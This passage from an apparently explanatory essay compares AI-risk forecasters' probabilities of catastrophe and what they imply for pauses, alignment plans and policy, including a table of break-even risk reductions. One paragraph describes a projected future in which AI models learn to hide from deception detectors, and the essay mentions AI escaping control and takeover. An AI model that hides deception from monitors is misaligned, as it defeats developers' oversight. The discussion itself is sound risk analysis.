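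The plan lowers the risk by 55 percentage points on the first reading and by 69 on the second. Either would be a very large benefit, but a forecaster who expected a policy to reduce the risk by less could easily seem to support it on one reading and oppose it on the other.

Alexander gives a 40 per cent chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If a pause removed all the danger, his p(doom) of 20 per cent would fall to 12. He doesn't lower it that far, because he thinks a pause is more likely in worlds that were already safer, such as those where AI develops slowly. He also expects a pause mostly to postpone the danger, perhaps for a long time, which doesn't lower p(doom).

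He says his real figure is probably a few points above 20 per cent assuming no pause, and a few points below it when he allows for one. He rounds both to 20 and admits he may be attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

### When a small risk is worth a delay

Alexander supports a slowdown even though he gives a much lower probability of catastrophe than Kokotajlo does. He values a few years without a catastrophe for their own sake, and he thinks a pause might also reduce the danger of dictatorship. He prefers limiting the speed of development to stopping it completely, because he expects that advancing technology will eventually let small groups build dangerous AI outside American and Chinese control.

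He also estimates that during a 30-year pause, humanity would have a 5 per cent chance of destroying itself with biological weapons, 5 per cent with nuclear weapons and 5 per cent through some form of social decline. If these risks are independent, the combined chance is about 14 per cent, not far below his figure for AI. He still thinks a 30-year pause would probably do more good than harm, and he calls shorter pauses of around five years "no-brainers".

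We can calculate from his numbers how much a pause would have to reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. The table below assumes that every country pauses, that the other dangers are spread evenly over the 30 years, and that building AI without a pause would have removed them. It counts only survival and gives no value to postponing a catastrophe. Each entry is the level below which the pause must bring the risk from AI.

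| Risk from AI without a pause | One-year pause | Five-year pause | 30-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.5% | Cannot pay |
| 20% | 19.6% | 17.9% | 6.7% |
| 70% | 69.8% | 69.2% | 65% |

A person who shares Aschenbrenner's 5 per cent estimate should therefore accept a one-year pause if it would cut the risk by just over a tenth. That reduction seems modest if the pause comes when AI can do useful alignment research, which is when he proposes to take his six months. They should reject a 30-year pause even if it made AI perfectly safe. A low probability of catastrophe limits how long a delay can be worthwhile, but it doesn't by itself justify going as fast as possible.

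Two assumptions make the pause look better than it is. The first is that everyone takes part. A country that pauses alone also risks being overtaken. The second is that only survival matters. Waiting also means that some people die of diseases that superintelligence could have cured, and someone who gives their lives enough weight might reject even a year's delay.

### When a large risk is not a reason to stop

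With a 70 per cent risk, the pause needs to achieve only a little to be worthwhile, because people have less to lose by spending time in other kinds of danger. But someone who thinks the risk will be 70 per cent whenever anyone builds superintelligence gains only five years from a five-year delay. The same is true if a rival would build an equally dangerous system in the meantime.

If Wikipedia's figure is roughly right, Hendrycks is at least as worried about catastrophe as Kokotajlo, yet *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a moratorium in favour of deterrence. Their high figures may well explain why both men want to prevent a race to superintelligence. But whether they rely on the threat of sabotage, as Hendrycks does, or on a treaty, as Kokotajlo does, depends on what each expects governments to do.

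Aschenbrenner's advice also changed without any published change in his probability of catastrophe. In 2023 he thought that using early AGI for alignment research might work, but he called it embarrassing that this was the best plan anyone had, and wanted it to be "Plan B or Plan E". By 2024 this plan was his own best guess, and his main advice was about security and the race with China. He had mentioned the need to beat China in 2023, but only as one reason why uncertainty about a model's safety would be so dangerous. He had also changed his expectations about when superintelligence would arrive, which could explain the new emphasis even if his estimate of the risk stayed the same.

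### Co-authors with different numbers

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Alexander all worked on *AI 2027*, but their stated probabilities of catastrophe range from 20 to 70 per cent. People can write a scenario together without agreeing on how likely it is. Alexander, for example, contributed while expecting AI to develop more slowly than it does in the scenario.

Plan A is a better test because it is a recommendation. Astral Codex Ten calls it a wish list rather than a prediction. Alexander, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent, helped to write it, as did Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt earlier estimated 7 per cent for a world with about ten years of internationally coordinated safety work, roughly half Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A. These people disagree about how dangerous AI is with and without the plan, but all of them apparently think the plan would make it much safer.

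Alexander thinks a really good alignment team, with years to work and plenty of computing power, would lower the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre team in a hurry. If a careful project lowered his estimate from 30 to 10 per cent and Kokotajlo's from 70 to 15, both would prefer it despite starting 40 points apart. They might disagree about how much to sacrifice for it, for example whether to accept an agreement that gave China a large share of American research.

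Alexander and Kokotajlo start from different points partly because their timelines differ. Alexander thinks there is an even chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge work by 2034, whereas Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. Alexander also expects automated researchers to become good at detecting deception before AI can escape control. In the future he considers most likely, developers train models against their lie detectors and some models learn to hide from them, but the detectors narrowly win.

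He does not put much weight on his own optimism, which he says may come from not understanding the alignment techniques well enough to see their flaws. He also says that most of the best alignment researchers are more pessimistic than he is. Someone who took this seriously might raise his 20 per cent estimate towards Kokotajlo's 70 without learning anything new about AI.

The AI Futures Project's members also disagree about the risk that a company's chief executive will use AI to become a dictator. In 2025 their guesses at the chance of this, if people avoided an AI takeover, ranged from 2 to 20 per cent. Those with higher guesses have more reason to worry about giving one company control of most computing power, even if this would give researchers more time to work on alignment. Two members with the same p(doom) could therefore disagree about whether to merge the leading AI projects.

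The evidence from co-authors is limited, partly because people choose to work with others who already share their general view. The AI Futures Project, for example, would be unlikely to include someone who wanted to race at any cost. Lifland's figure is also more than three years old, and *Superintelligence Strategy* can't serve as a test unless Schmidt and Wang state their own probabilities. Plan A does show, however, that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe.

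### Whether the numbers can guide policy

A sceptic can reasonably object that these figures are too vague to guide policy. Forecasters have no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate, they mean different things by catastrophe, and even Alexander admits he chose a round number partly for how it sounds. On this view, a government should not base its AI policy on the difference between 20 and 35 per cent, because both figures are guesses.

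The usual reply is that nobody can avoid estimating the risk. A government that lets companies go ahead is also taking a risk, and its decision makes sense only if it thinks the risk is small enough or that slowing down wouldn't help. On the figures in the table, a government that cared only about survival and rejected a one-year worldwide pause would have to believe that the pause would lower the risk from AI by less than half a percentage point. That belief may be right, but the government can't defend its decision by saying that the risk is unknown.

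This reply is sound, but it supports less than people sometimes claim. We can't infer a particular p(doom) from a government's decision to go ahead, because the government may be thinking about a rival or the benefits of AI instead of the danger. The reply also doesn't show that officials should adopt the estimate of whichever expert seems most impressive. They need to know only whether the risk is above or below the level at which their decision would change. A rough range is often enough for that, even one as wide as 10 to 70 per cent. Every number in that range would justify a one-year pause that had few drawbacks and reduced the risk by a twentieth.

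The estimates are least useful when the best policy changes somewhere within their range. A country that would change its policy at 25 per cent gets little help from experts who say 20 and 70. It would learn more by asking each expert how their estimate would change after two more years of safety work, and how it would change if China didn't stop. Erdil and Kokotajlo came closer to this kind of discussion than most. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but according to Patel the two agreed that the world needs a workable plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it expects to need a treaty.
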